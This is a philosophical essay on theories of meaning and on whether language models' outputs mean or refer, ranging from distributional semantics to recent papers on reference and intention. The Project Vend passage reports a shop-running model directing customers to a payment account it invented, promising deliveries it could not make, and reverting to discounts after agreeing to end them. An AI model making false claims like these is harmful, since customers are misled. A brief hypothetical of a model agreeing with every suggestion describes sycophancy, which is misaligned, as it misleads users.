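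The theories still conflict in some cases. Suppose an accidental duplicate of a German speaker asks for "ein Buch". On Block's account, the word already plays its usual role in the duplicate's thinking, and a Gricean may add that the duplicate intends its hearer to recognise what it wants. Millikan has to say that the duplicate has no intentions and wants nothing. This is a disagreement about the same utterance, so saying that the theories describe different jobs wouldn't settle it. Grice and Millikan also disagree about ordinary conversation, since Millikan doesn't think a hearer normally has to recognise the speaker's intentions to believe what he is told.

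None of these theories identifies meaning with a single mental process. Grice denies that his account requires one, Putnam holds that meaning depends partly on things outside the head, conceptual role theories include inferences that are never made, and theories based on function make meaning depend on the past. They are therefore compatible with the *Blue Book*'s narrower conclusion, but they challenge the further claim that "meaning" has no regular function to describe.

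Aristotle's example of "healthy" suggests how a single account of meaning might succeed without finding a feature common to every use. A diet is healthy because it produces health, and a complexion because it is a sign of health. Both uses depend on a central one, the health of a person. Grice in effect proposed that speaker's meaning is central to language in this way. If he was right, Wittgenstein's comparison with odd jobs misses the most important fact about the word "meaning", which is how its uses depend on one another. Searle's example of the soldier is a reason to doubt that the dependence runs in only one direction. Even a complete reduction of word meaning to speakers' intentions would not explain the sense in which a liar doesn't mean what he says, because in Grice's sense he does mean it.

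## From word counts to chatbots: is a pattern in text a use?

While philosophers were debating what gives words their meaning, some linguists asked how much of a word's meaning they could recover by recording which words occur near it. In "Distributional Structure" (1954), the American linguist Zellig Harris held that words differ in meaning roughly as much as their surroundings differ. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same surroundings, so he counted them as synonyms, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share fewer surroundings. A linguist could in principle make these comparisons without knowing what an oculist does. Linguists now call this approach *distributional semantics*.

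The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *Back to Bacon*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, calls this remark the implicit slogan of research on language models. Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, illustrates it with "ass", which people habitually use in phrases such as "You silly ass!" Just before this, he quotes Wittgenstein on meaning as use, though the post points out that the passages he cites concern more general questions about meaning.

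Firth thought that a word's company, the words it usually appears with, was only one part of its meaning. He wanted to split meaning into components and study sounds, grammar, company and the situation in which people speak. His description of a situation would cover the people in it, what they said and did, the relevant objects, and the effect of the words. He warned readers not to confuse a word's company with its context. He also refused to treat meaning as a relation in a hidden mental process, a position close to that of the *Blue Book*.

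Brunila and LaViolette (2022) observe that textbooks on language processing cite Harris and Firth together but seldom discuss how much their theories differ. Harris's theory is the closer precedent for a system that has only text. Firth thought speech had to serve people's dealings with the world around them, and he remarked that parrots manage some of the phonetics "but nothing of speech".

Wittgenstein has a more direct connection with early computing through Margaret Masterman, one of the students to whom he dictated the *Blue Book*. Liu (2021), in *Wittgenstein in the Machine*, quotes a letter about the dictation from Alice Ambrose, another of these students. According to the letter, thirty or forty people came to one of his courses in 1933, which distressed him, and after a few weeks he stopped lecturing and dictated the book to five of them, including Ambrose and Masterman. The group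 soon grew to seven, and Masterman dropped out in the third term after some unpleasantness that Ambrose had forgotten. Sowa, reviewing *Language, Cohesion and Form*, a collection of Masterman's papers, also includes her in the group but says there were six students.

In 1954, Masterman started the Cambridge Language Research Unit, one of the first groups to attempt machine translation. In her article "Words", she makes up a speech in which "ward" occurs eighteen times. The speaker warns a man named Ward to parry a blow with the ward of his sword or end up in a cell in Acre. The first "ward" could mean almost anything, but the possibilities narrow as the speech goes on.

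Her unit tried to make a machine narrow them in a similar way. *Roget's Thesaurus* lists a word under several headings, so a program can compare the headings of neighbouring words and keep those they share. "Bank" and "river" might share a heading about water, while "bank" and "loan" share one about money. Liu considers this the forerunner of later methods for telling a word's senses apart. But it relied on a thesaurus compiled by people who already knew what the words meant, whereas later programs used only text.

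### Counting neighbours

Here is a text of seven sentences:

- The river left mud on the bank.
- Water covered the bank.
- The water in the river was brown with mud.
- The bank charges interest on the money it lends.
- The bank keeps its money in a safe.
- The interest on the loan cost her a lot of money.
- The loan was cheap because the interest was low.

The table shows how many sentences "bank", "river" and "loan" each share with four other words.

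| | water | mud | money | interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| river | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| loan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row is a vector. A common way to compare two of them is to compute the *cosine* of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

With counts like these, the cosine is 1 if the two words have the same neighbours in the same proportions, and 0 if they have none in common. For "bank" and "river" it is

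$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0 + 1 \times 0}{\sqrt{7} \times \sqrt{5}} \approx 0.51.$$

The cosine is 0.68 for "bank" and "loan" and 0 for "river" and "loan". "Bank" and "loan" never occur in the same sentence here, but they have a higher cosine than "bank" and "river", which do, because the cosine compares the words that each one occurs with rather than how often the two occur together.

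In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, which replaces counting with prediction. It trains a small network to predict a word's neighbours, or the word from its neighbours, and uses the numbers learnt for each word as its vector. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". However, the usual test excludes those three words as answers, and without that rule the answer would often be "king". Both methods give "bank" a single vector that covers both its river and money senses.

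Transformers, the networks behind current language models, get round this with attention. From each word's vector, the network computes three more, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, using numbers it has learnt in training. To update "bank", it compares the query for "bank" with the key of "bank" itself and of each word before it. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$$

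Here *q* is the query, *k* with a subscript is the key of a particular word, and *d* is the length of the key. The network then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that the values are the rows of the table, and that half the weight for "bank" goes to itself and half to one other word. In "The river burst its bank", that word is "river", so the new vector for "bank" is halfway between the two rows, at (1, 1.5, 1, 0.5). In "She got a loan from the bank", the new vector is (0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5). The cosines change with the vectors.

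| | with "river" | with "loan" |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" before attention | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| "bank" in "The river burst its bank" | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| "bank" in "She got a loan from the bank" | 0.30 | 0.90 |

A real model learns how much weight to give each word, applies such weightings many times in each layer, and adds the result to the old vector instead of replacing it. By the last layer, the vector for "bank" may contain information about all the preceding text.

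### What the grocer does with the slip

These vectors contain information about how people use words, and Wittgenstein's work offers support for connecting that with meaning. The *Blue Book* says that a sign gets its significance from the system of signs to which it belongs. Reto Gubelmann (2022), whom *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* quotes, describes word vectors as powerful ways to "register the use of words". That seems right, but registering how a word is used isn't the same as using the word, just as a till roll records a shop's sales without making them.

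Wittgenstein introduces language-games in the *Blue Book* with an early version of his example of the shopkeeper and the five red apples. A grocer receives a slip reading "six apples", finds the shelf with the matching label, and counts to six, putting a fruit in a bag for each number.

Suppose a language model receives a description of this scene that breaks off just before saying how many apples were in the bag. It will likely give a high probability to "six", the number at which the grocer stopped counting. But the model's prediction is right if it fits the text, whereas the grocer's counting has to fit the apples.

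The grocer acts on the slip by moving apples from a shelf to a bag. If he stops at five, the customer can count them and send him back. If nobody notices, somebody goes without an apple. Models train on a vast number of descriptions of such actions, corrections and consequences, but a model that only predicts text doesn't take part in what they describe.

Training does involve correction of a kind, since every poor prediction leads to a small change in the weights, but the standard is the word that somebody wrote. If a novelist wrote that the grocer was tired and put in five, training will push the model towards "five". Post-training is more like teaching, because people judge whether a response is good, though they are still mostly judging text.

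A system trained only on text might still be able to use words. Wittgenstein distinguishes teaching as a drill, which causes the pupil to respond as he does, much as an electrician's work causes a switch to light a bulb, from teaching that supplies a rule the pupil consults when he acts. As a cause, he says, the teaching "drops out of our considerations". He finds it conceivable, if paradoxical, that somebody might understand and obey orders without ever having learnt the language. If he is right, a model's training doesn't settle whether it uses words. That depends on whether its words now have a part in anything besides producing more words.

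### The octopus

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), which claims that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

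The octopus does well with small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that this is a great idea, because B used to say such things, but it couldn't build one. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. Bender and Koller expect this to expose the octopus, because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to and has no useful reply to copy.

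As a prediction about what text can teach, this has held up poorly. A current chatbot will give reasonable advice about bears, because people have written a great deal about them and its training text is far larger than two castaways' correspondence. Bender and Koller can reply that an octopus with more text to learn from still wouldn't know what the advice was about. That may be true, but if good advice wouldn't show that the octopus understood, bad advice isn't the main reason to deny it. The argument rests on their view that meaning connects language with something outside it, in particular with what a speaker intends to communicate.

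### Context and co-text

Wittgenstein's grocer deals with a customer and some apples as well as with words, which gives us another way to describe what the octopus lacks. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt uses the linguists' term *co-text* for the text that surrounds a word. *Context* includes the co-text, but also the situation, what people are doing, their purposes and much else. Someone who writes "This is a very insightful paper" may be praising it or being sarcastic, and the co-text may not show which. Durt thinks that language models work only on co-text, and that talk of their "understanding context" relies on the double meaning of "context".

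Durt argues mainly against the computer scientist Christopher Manning. In Manning's example, a person who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows something of what the word means. Manning concludes that meaning can come from connections between words, and that models therefore learn meanings too. Durt replies that the explanation helps only someone who already understands "oboe" or "Indian". A person who knew no Chinese and learnt only how the characters in a Chinese book relate to one another would understand little from it. A small child, by contrast, can learn "cat" from one example because cats, and people who point at things, are already part of the child's life.

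This is a good reply to Manning, since someone who knows the language may learn something very different from a definition than someone who doesn't. Durt also accepts that models do much more than repeat fragments of text. People wrote the training text in particular situations, so its patterns carry traces of those situations. He thinks calculating with these patterns can make up for a surprising amount of missing context.

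Durt is less persuasive about sensors. He says that connecting a camera and motors to a model would give it only "more co-text", because the camera's signals would be further data related to other data. But one could say the same about the signals that travel from a person's eyes to the brain. If this doesn't prevent people from having a context, then turning light into data doesn't by itself prevent a machine from having one. Durt could argue instead that a child lives among cats and people before learning any words. That seems a better argument, but it concerns what a creature does with its surroundings, and a machine might come to do some of it.

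### Wittgensteinians for and against

Several philosophers have recently applied Wittgenstein to language models, mostly sceptically. Fenoglio (2026) summarises a number of them in *Asymmetric Communication*. Mallory uses Wittgenstein's rejection of meaning as an inner item, and his doubts about explaining what people say by their understanding, to explain how a model can produce coherent language without understanding as people do. Mollema accepts that models are language users in a functional sense but thinks we should resist the temptation to describe them in psychological terms. Bottazzi and colleagues go further, because they think that fluent models bewitch us and that statistical regularity is no substitute for the "dynamic constancy" of human practice, presumably the way people keep to a word's use while adapting it to new cases.

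If Mallory is right, we can't infer that a system has understanding inside it because it talks well, or that its talk is empty because engineers find only calculation inside. Both common inferences treat understanding as a hidden cause of good performance, an assumption Wittgenstein questioned. Rejecting that assumption leaves open whether to say that models understand.

One can also argue from Wittgenstein that language models do understand. On this argument, understanding a word is the public skill of using it correctly in many language-games, and models have learnt from records of all of them. They can explain, joke, translate and apologise in appropriate places. They may lack an inner experience of meaning, but this is no objection. Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's. The word could still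 have a use, but the thing in the box would play no part in it, and the box might even be empty.

Gubelmann holds a cautious version of this view. He thinks that whether a being understands language depends on how well it adapts, on its own, to a wide variety of linguistic tasks. Models now do well by this standard. But Wittgenstein uses the beetle to remove only a private object from the account of meaning, and the grocer's counting isn't private. Someone can accept everything he says about the beetle and still insist that the use of "six" includes counting things out, and that a system which has only written about counting has mastered just part of that use.

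*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* suggests that conversation may supply the missing part. A bare model doesn't take part in any social practice, but a chatbot talks with people, who notice misunderstandings and correct them. Conversation does add something, since correction now happens during use as well as in training. But it adds little action unless somebody does something because of what the chatbot says.

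Fenoglio thinks it is a mistake to look for the missing ingredient in the machine. He describes conversations with models as a new kind of language-game in which people do all the judging of what is correct, bear all the responsibility, and decide what, if anything, an output counts for. A person who says that a bridge is safe can be challenged, has to give reasons, and loses credibility if it collapses. Following the American philosopher Robert Brandom, Fenoglio takes such accountability to be necessary for really saying something. It is a position among other people rather than a capability, so better performance could not supply it, though he leaves open whether future institutions might.

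This explains well why we blame a company and not its chatbot for bad advice. But as a reading of Wittgenstein, it requires more than the simplest language-games do. A small child can ask for a slab, or fetch one, before anyone holds the child responsible for what he says. And the criteria in the *Investigations* concern what a pupil goes on to do, so if no performance could ever count, they could not settle anything about a machine.

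*Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (Wallis, 2026) starts from a language-game in the *Brown Book*, in which a child learns to bring a block when the builder calls "block!" and a slab when he calls "slab!". Wallis suggests that the child at first has no idea of a slab as a kind of thing, and only connects a sound with carrying. If the builder always asks for three blocks and then a pyramid, the child may learn to pick up the pyramid before the builder calls for it. The builder will think the child knows a tower is being built, but the child may just remember what usually comes next.

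Wallis believes that language models work like this. In his view, they "do" language rather than understand it, by completing familiar sequences of activities. He says they avoid the problem of connecting symbols with things because activities belong to the agent itself. This account fits the child better than the model. The child's sequence consists of things he has done with his hands, whereas a model that has learnt from text has a sequence of words about carrying blocks. Wallis himself says that an activity needs an agent with a body, and he partly concedes the point about models when he suggests that one may recommend putting glue on pizza because it has never tasted glue.

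### A model behind the counter

Many models now work as agents, so their words can place an order as well as describe one. "Project Vend" describes an experiment in spring 2025 in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Newer agents take on much longer tasks, usually in programming, but this one is easy to compare with Wittgenstein's grocer.

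The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs, the firm that helped run the experiment, filled the refrigerator. When a staff member asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, the model found suppliers, so the request led to something besides more words. In Sellars's terms, the model's orders were steps out of language, though, like many shop managers, it needed other people to complete them.

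It also made mistakes that fit the text but didn't work in the shop. For a while, it told customers to send their money to a payment account that it had made up. An invented account name can fit a message about paying as well as a real one does, but nobody can send money to it. The model also announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A shopkeeper might write that sentence, but the model had no way to do what it said. In a second trial with newer models, the shop largely stopped losing money, so these mistakes are poor evidence of what models can't do, but they help to separate fitting the co-text from having a use in the shop.

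The model did receive some correction. A customer pointed out that a discount for Anthropic's staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Its weights hadn't changed, and a correction of this kind lasts only while some record of it is in the text the model receives. Agents that write programs often get stricter correction, because a faulty program won't run and the agent tries again after receiving an error message. This suggests that Fenoglio's claim that only people enforce correctness is too strong, although he could answer that people designed the tests. But people also made the grocer's scales, which can show that a bag is too light without relying on anyone's opinion.

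Durt could object that the model still has nothing but co-text, because orders, complaints and error messages all reach it as text. That is true of the model's input, but the grocer's slip was text as well, and the game was more than an exchange of text because apples went into the bag. Action alone isn't enough, since a vending machine dispenses a drink when someone presses a button, and hardly anybody would say that it uses the word on the button. The shop model differs in how much it could do with the same words, such as looking for the milk, explaining that there wasn't any left, or changing its price.

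What the model said about prices affected the shop, which lost money, but Anthropic bore the loss, and nothing happened to the model that corresponds to an employee losing his job. Fenoglio considers this gap decisive. Wittgenstein's description of the grocer doesn't mention any such risk. The slip has its use because of what the grocer does with it, and he would still count out six apples if he were the owner's son and in no danger of dismissal. By that simpler standard, the model's words had a use in the shop when they brought in milk or changed a price, but the promise about the blazer was only text.

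## Whether a model's words mean anything: reference and intention, 2020 to 2026

The model in Anthropic's shop never delivered anything in a blue blazer, so most people would call its announcement false. But only a sentence that means something can be false, and some philosophers deny that a language model's sentences mean anything at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend this view with two premises:

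1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have intentions of the right kind.

If both are true, a model's outputs have no literal meaning. This conclusion is about the words themselves, not only about whether a speaker means anything by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can talk about Aristotle without having met him, so their argument, unlike the octopus argument, doesn't depend on models having no contact with the things they write about.

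### From "bat" to every word

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she has mistaken a piece of sports equipment there for the animal. Her hearers can see what it is and naturally think she is talking about the equipment, which would make her remark true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her remark false. If they are right, her intention determines what "bat" means even when her hearers have good reason to choose the other reading.

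In another case, Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker has in mind, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The earlier speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report, and Sita may not know what she is reporting. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this as a kind of deference but think it rare. If Sita knew only that the thing in the window was one kind of bat or the other, it would be very odd for her to say "A bat is stuck in the window."

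Other sentences also depend on the speaker for part of their meaning. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman may be wearing the glasses, and either may own them. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, starting with the sentence "There is something in the boot." In British English the boot can be a car's luggage space, but in Canadian English it is footwear. The letters don't determine which conventions apply, so the speaker's intention must. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, conventions are arbitrary, and infinitely many possible languages could give the same strings different meanings. So even a word with only one meaning in English needs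 a speaker who is using it as a word of English. Intention has limits, since a speaker who says "boot" can't expect an audience in Toronto to think of a car. But they hold that without any intention, no particular conventions apply.

I think this step is the weakest in the argument. The "bat" cases show that an intention can determine which of two existing English meanings a word has. Without that intention, one could conclude that the sentence is ambiguous but not meaningless. Something other than intention could also make a sentence English and not a sentence of some merely possible language. A model writes "boot" because English speakers wrote it, and that history might be enough to do this.

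Hattiangadi and Schoubye base the second premise on how models work. Tokens often don't coincide with meaningful units, and a transformer could process brain scans or protein data in much the same way as text. Developers train it to predict tokens, so any implicit intention it has would be to predict the next one. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true only of the starting vector, which attention then changes, as it did for "bank". They can reply that the changed vector is still a list of numbers, open to infinitely many interpretations. But a pattern of activity in Sita's brain is also open to infinitely many interpretations if one ignores everything it is connected with.

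### Learning from meaningless answers

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, people have been learning a great deal from meaningless answers. They explain this by saying that readers give the output an *ersatz* meaning. If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like "A bat is stuck in the window", Sita would read it automatically and think of one kind of bat or the other, though she would readily agree that the trail itself meant nothing. People who read a model's output similarly pretend, in effect, that a competent speaker wrote it.

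Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." If "bat" means the animal, the reply is relevant and likely to be true, so this is the best reading for someone who wants to learn something. She can gain knowledge by reading the reply that way, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it isn't knowledge by testimony, because nobody has told her anything.

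The comparison with the ant doesn't explain why this pretence works so well for a model's output, when people would learn little zoology from ant trails. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain this by saying that a model reproduces patterns in sentences written by people who knew about bats, but their opponents think this connection with human sentences gives the output its meaning.

The opponents disagree about how it does so. To compare their views, suppose a woman about to clear out an old cricket pavilion asks a chatbot what to watch out for. Its reply includes the sentence "If you find a bat in the roof, leave it there and ask for advice." The animal is the more likely reading of "bat", but someone may have stored a valuable old cricket bat up there.

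### Borrowed words

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) also begins with ants, whose trail looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The same words then appear in a text message from Luke, who is taking a logic class and has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. That sentence was false, because Gödel proved the result. Luke's message is still a false claim about Peano rather than a true one about Gödel. His only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, so that belief can't be what connects his word to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think the connection comes from the history of the name in Luke's community, which leads back to Peano. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, even if the model has no access to that history.

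This removes one reason for denying that a model's words refer, but Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that the words do refer. Whether they do depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. Membership may require an implicit intention to use words as others do, like the one a small child has but can't describe. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have such an intention.

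Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. He learns to send sensible messages, and it seems that when he writes "Peano" he refers to Peano. The case is a good reply to the view that reference requires seeing or touching things. It is less helpful on the question of intentions, because Izzy is human and already has them, as his message "Get me out of here!" shows.

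Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with an example from Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor, so a person who borrows a name must intend to keep its reference. They add that a general intention to follow the community wouldn't always be enough. It wouldn't settle what the woman at the pavilion means by "bat", since English speakers use the word for both things.

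Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model's design may take the place of this intention. He assumes that models have no mental states like ours. Kripke needed the intention because people are free to use a name they have heard in a new way. Developers, however, build a model to keep using words as its training text uses them, and Koch thinks this secures the same continuity. He applies the argument to names and to words for kinds of things, which would presumably include "bat". The argument has some force against the aardvark example, which shows that a new intention can break the connection with Napoleon but doesn't show that only an intention can preserve it.

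Mitchell Green objects that models don't use words in the same way as people, since they work with vectors and can't see that a beach ball is red. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was describing what engineers build models to do, whatever the mechanism, and that people can use names for things they couldn't recognise. Green prefers to rely on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. A person can do this in Swahili without understanding the language. Koch replies that a phatic act needs an intention too, because a cough that sounds like "go" isn't the word "go", even if the person coughing knows English grammar.

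A harder problem for causal accounts is that many things share a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise it against Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who hold that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant source of the information it received in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learnt about the name, then on this view the name will refer to the boxer even in a message telling another Muhammad his credit score. Koch also needs an answer, because a model can continue more than one past use of a word. He could say that different parts of the training text influence the output in different contexts. Texts about roosting animals probably contributed more to the sentence about the roof than texts about cricket did, and if so, the model was continuing the use of "bat" for the animal.

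In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Jessica Pepp goes further and drops the requirement of an intention. Millière and Buckner report that she appeals to children's competence with language and to cases where people refer involuntarily, and concludes that mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Words get one from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, and the other from the language in use. She holds that human speech has both, but a model's output has only the second, which she considers real meaning. The philosopher Emma Borg takes a similar view. In Millière and Buckner's summary, a model's sentences have the content that sentences of that type have in the language, through deference to the community, although the model lacks the original intentionality that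 agency would require.

In English, the pavilion sentence can be about an animal or a piece of equipment, and neither Pepp's second kind of meaning nor Borg's type-level content obviously determines which. This result is modest, but it still leaves the sentence with two possible meanings rather than none.

### Photocopies and Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, distinguish *basic* meaning, which only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce, from *derivative* meaning. For example, if a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. They use *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models are cultural technologies like photocopiers and libraries, so their words can have only derivative meaning.

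Unlike a photocopier, a model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald approach this difficulty by considering simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole would have no meaning, because the words came together by chance. Another program replaces the names in a sentence with other names and prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

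A model must preserve more than grammar for its new sentences to be meaningful, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. Lederman and Mahowald argue that current models also preserve intelligibility. They produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and would very likely produce gibberish after training on gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit both the meanings of its words and the way they fit together, even if the model understands no more of it than a photocopier understands of what it copies.

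Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning, but deny that a model is sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a language, English\*, with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If texts in English\* had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model would learn the same weights from them and write the same sentences. This seems right, but a photocopier is also insensitive to the difference. It would make identical copies of an English page and an identical-looking English\* page, and each copy would still mean what its original meant.

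Lederman and Mahowald themselves find a different problem for bibliotechnism in names that a model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name, and give facts about the person without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid, had a part in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, though probably no one in the training text had used it for him. Another task asks a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and use the names to describe it. Lederman and Mahowald expect models to succeed at this, but they assume success for the sake of argument and haven't measured it.

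A defender of derivative meaning could look for a human intention elsewhere. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- *The people who judge responses in post-training.* A model without this training could probably do the tasks well enough for its names to have an equal claim to refer.
- *The designers.* Two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
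- *The user.* A random process could happen to produce the same prompt, and they think the name would still refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader.* They find this the most promising, but readers can make equally good sense of words that the wind has blown into the sand.

Not everyone will share their judgement about the random prompt. The objection about designers is also less damaging than it looks, since people often use devices in ways their makers never thought of. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues against Koch that no chain of human communication reaches a model's names, but that what the model writes can still have meaning and be true or false. Its subtitle includes the terms "design intention" and "derivative reference".

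Lederman and Mahowald also consider dropping the assumption that models have no intentions. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it is rational and has them. Supposing that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre explains what it wrote and predicts how it would answer further questions. Anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should therefore count invented names as some evidence that models have intentions. If models do have intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise is false. Pepp suggests a less demanding explanation, that a model might have something in mind in a primitive way that doesn't require full beliefs or intentions.

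### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill avoid the problem of reference by appealing to conceptual roles. They point out, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. Such words get their meaning from their connections with other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about these connections. On this account, "bat" in the pavilion sentence means the animal if the model connects the word with wings and roosting in the right way, whether or not the word refers to bats.

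Hattiangadi and Schoubye test the idea on "and", the word that suits it best. They grant that a model may follow much the same pattern that Horwich gives for "and". But an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, and nobody would say that the circuit means *and*. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if the items it connects already have content. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that "bat" has a far richer set of connections than "and", so fewer things would share that set. Even so, Block's version of the theory included perception and action, and it is unclear whether statistical connections between words can replace them.

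None of these philosophers discusses the pavilion, so the verdicts below are inferred from what they say about other examples, and the last column is partly conjecture.

| Account | Does the sentence mean anything? | What settles which bat? |
|---|---|---|
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | Nothing; the reader picks the more useful reading |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if the model belongs to the community | Perhaps an implicit intention, since the word's history includes both |
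| Koch | Yes | Whichever past use the model is continuing |
| Pepp | Yes, through the language | Perhaps something the model "has in mind" |
| Borg | Yes, as a sentence of English | Not the sentence type alone |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes, derivatively | The human texts from which the sentence inherits its meaning |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Yes, through conceptual role | The word's connections with other words |

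### "Which bat did you mean?"

Most of these replies are attempts to find a substitute for a speaker's intention. Wittgenstein's example of a painter who intends to portray Mr N raises the question of what the intention was, since it was no particular state of mind. Suppose that Mr N has an identical twin. The picture looks equally like both men, and the painter may have thought only about the shadow under the nose while he worked. It can still be a portrait of N, because N sat for it and the painter would have said "N" if asked who it was.

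Sita's case is similar. She took the thing in the window for an animal, so she might have gone to find a towel to catch it, and she would have answered "the animal" if asked which bat she meant. These facts are enough to explain why her remark was false. The example therefore supports the view that something about the speaker matters, but not the view that an intention must be in her mind as a separate item when she says "bat".

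Suppose the woman at the pavilion asks the chatbot the same question, "Which sort of bat did you mean?", and it replies, "I meant the animal." Attention lets the model use the vectors for the earlier "bat", so its answer can depend on how it processed that word. But if she pasted the whole conversation into another company's chatbot, that chatbot might well also say it had meant the animal, although it hadn't written the advice. So the first chatbot's answer seems more like a reader's interpretation than a report of what it had meant.

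Wittgenstein, however, doesn't think such an answer has to report an earlier act. In his example of the friend who is asked about Mr N, the conversation makes the connection. A model's answer can make a similar one. Once the chatbot has said it meant the animal, the woman knows which reading to act on, and if the next message begins "It may be asleep", she will know that "it" is the animal.

But people's answers to such questions are sometimes wrong, like the embarrassed friend's, so an answer must do more than make a connection. With a model, unlike the friend, someone can return to the point just after it wrote "bat", ask which sort it means, and repeat this fifty times. If the answer is "the animal" every time, the later answer agrees with a disposition the model already had. If it is "the animal" thirty times and "a cricket bat" twenty times, the model's dispositions had not settled the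 matter, and the model chose only when it gave the later answer. Another test is to ask "You meant a cricket bat, didn't you?", because a model that agreed with every such suggestion would give little evidence of having meant anything in particular.

The same test applies to Marion Starlight. Early in the description, the only clue might be that she was born in the eighteenth century. If the model named Robespierre whenever someone stopped it there and asked who she was, it would be reasonable to say that the name already stood for him. If it named Marie Antoinette on one run and Danton on another, the name would have come to refer to a particular person only as the clues accumulated. Even all the clues together don't quite rule out Saint-Just, who also sat on the Committee and went to the guillotine with Robespierre.

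Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a good answer to the charge that they are looking for an inner event. They deny that speakers perform "a kind of mental ceremony" with every word. The intentions they require are mostly *implicit*: a speaker may have them without being able to put them into words. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. When a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", her implicit intention is the fact that this thought explains her words. The painter's preoccupation with the shadow is no objection to this, as long as his thought of N explains why he painted what he did.

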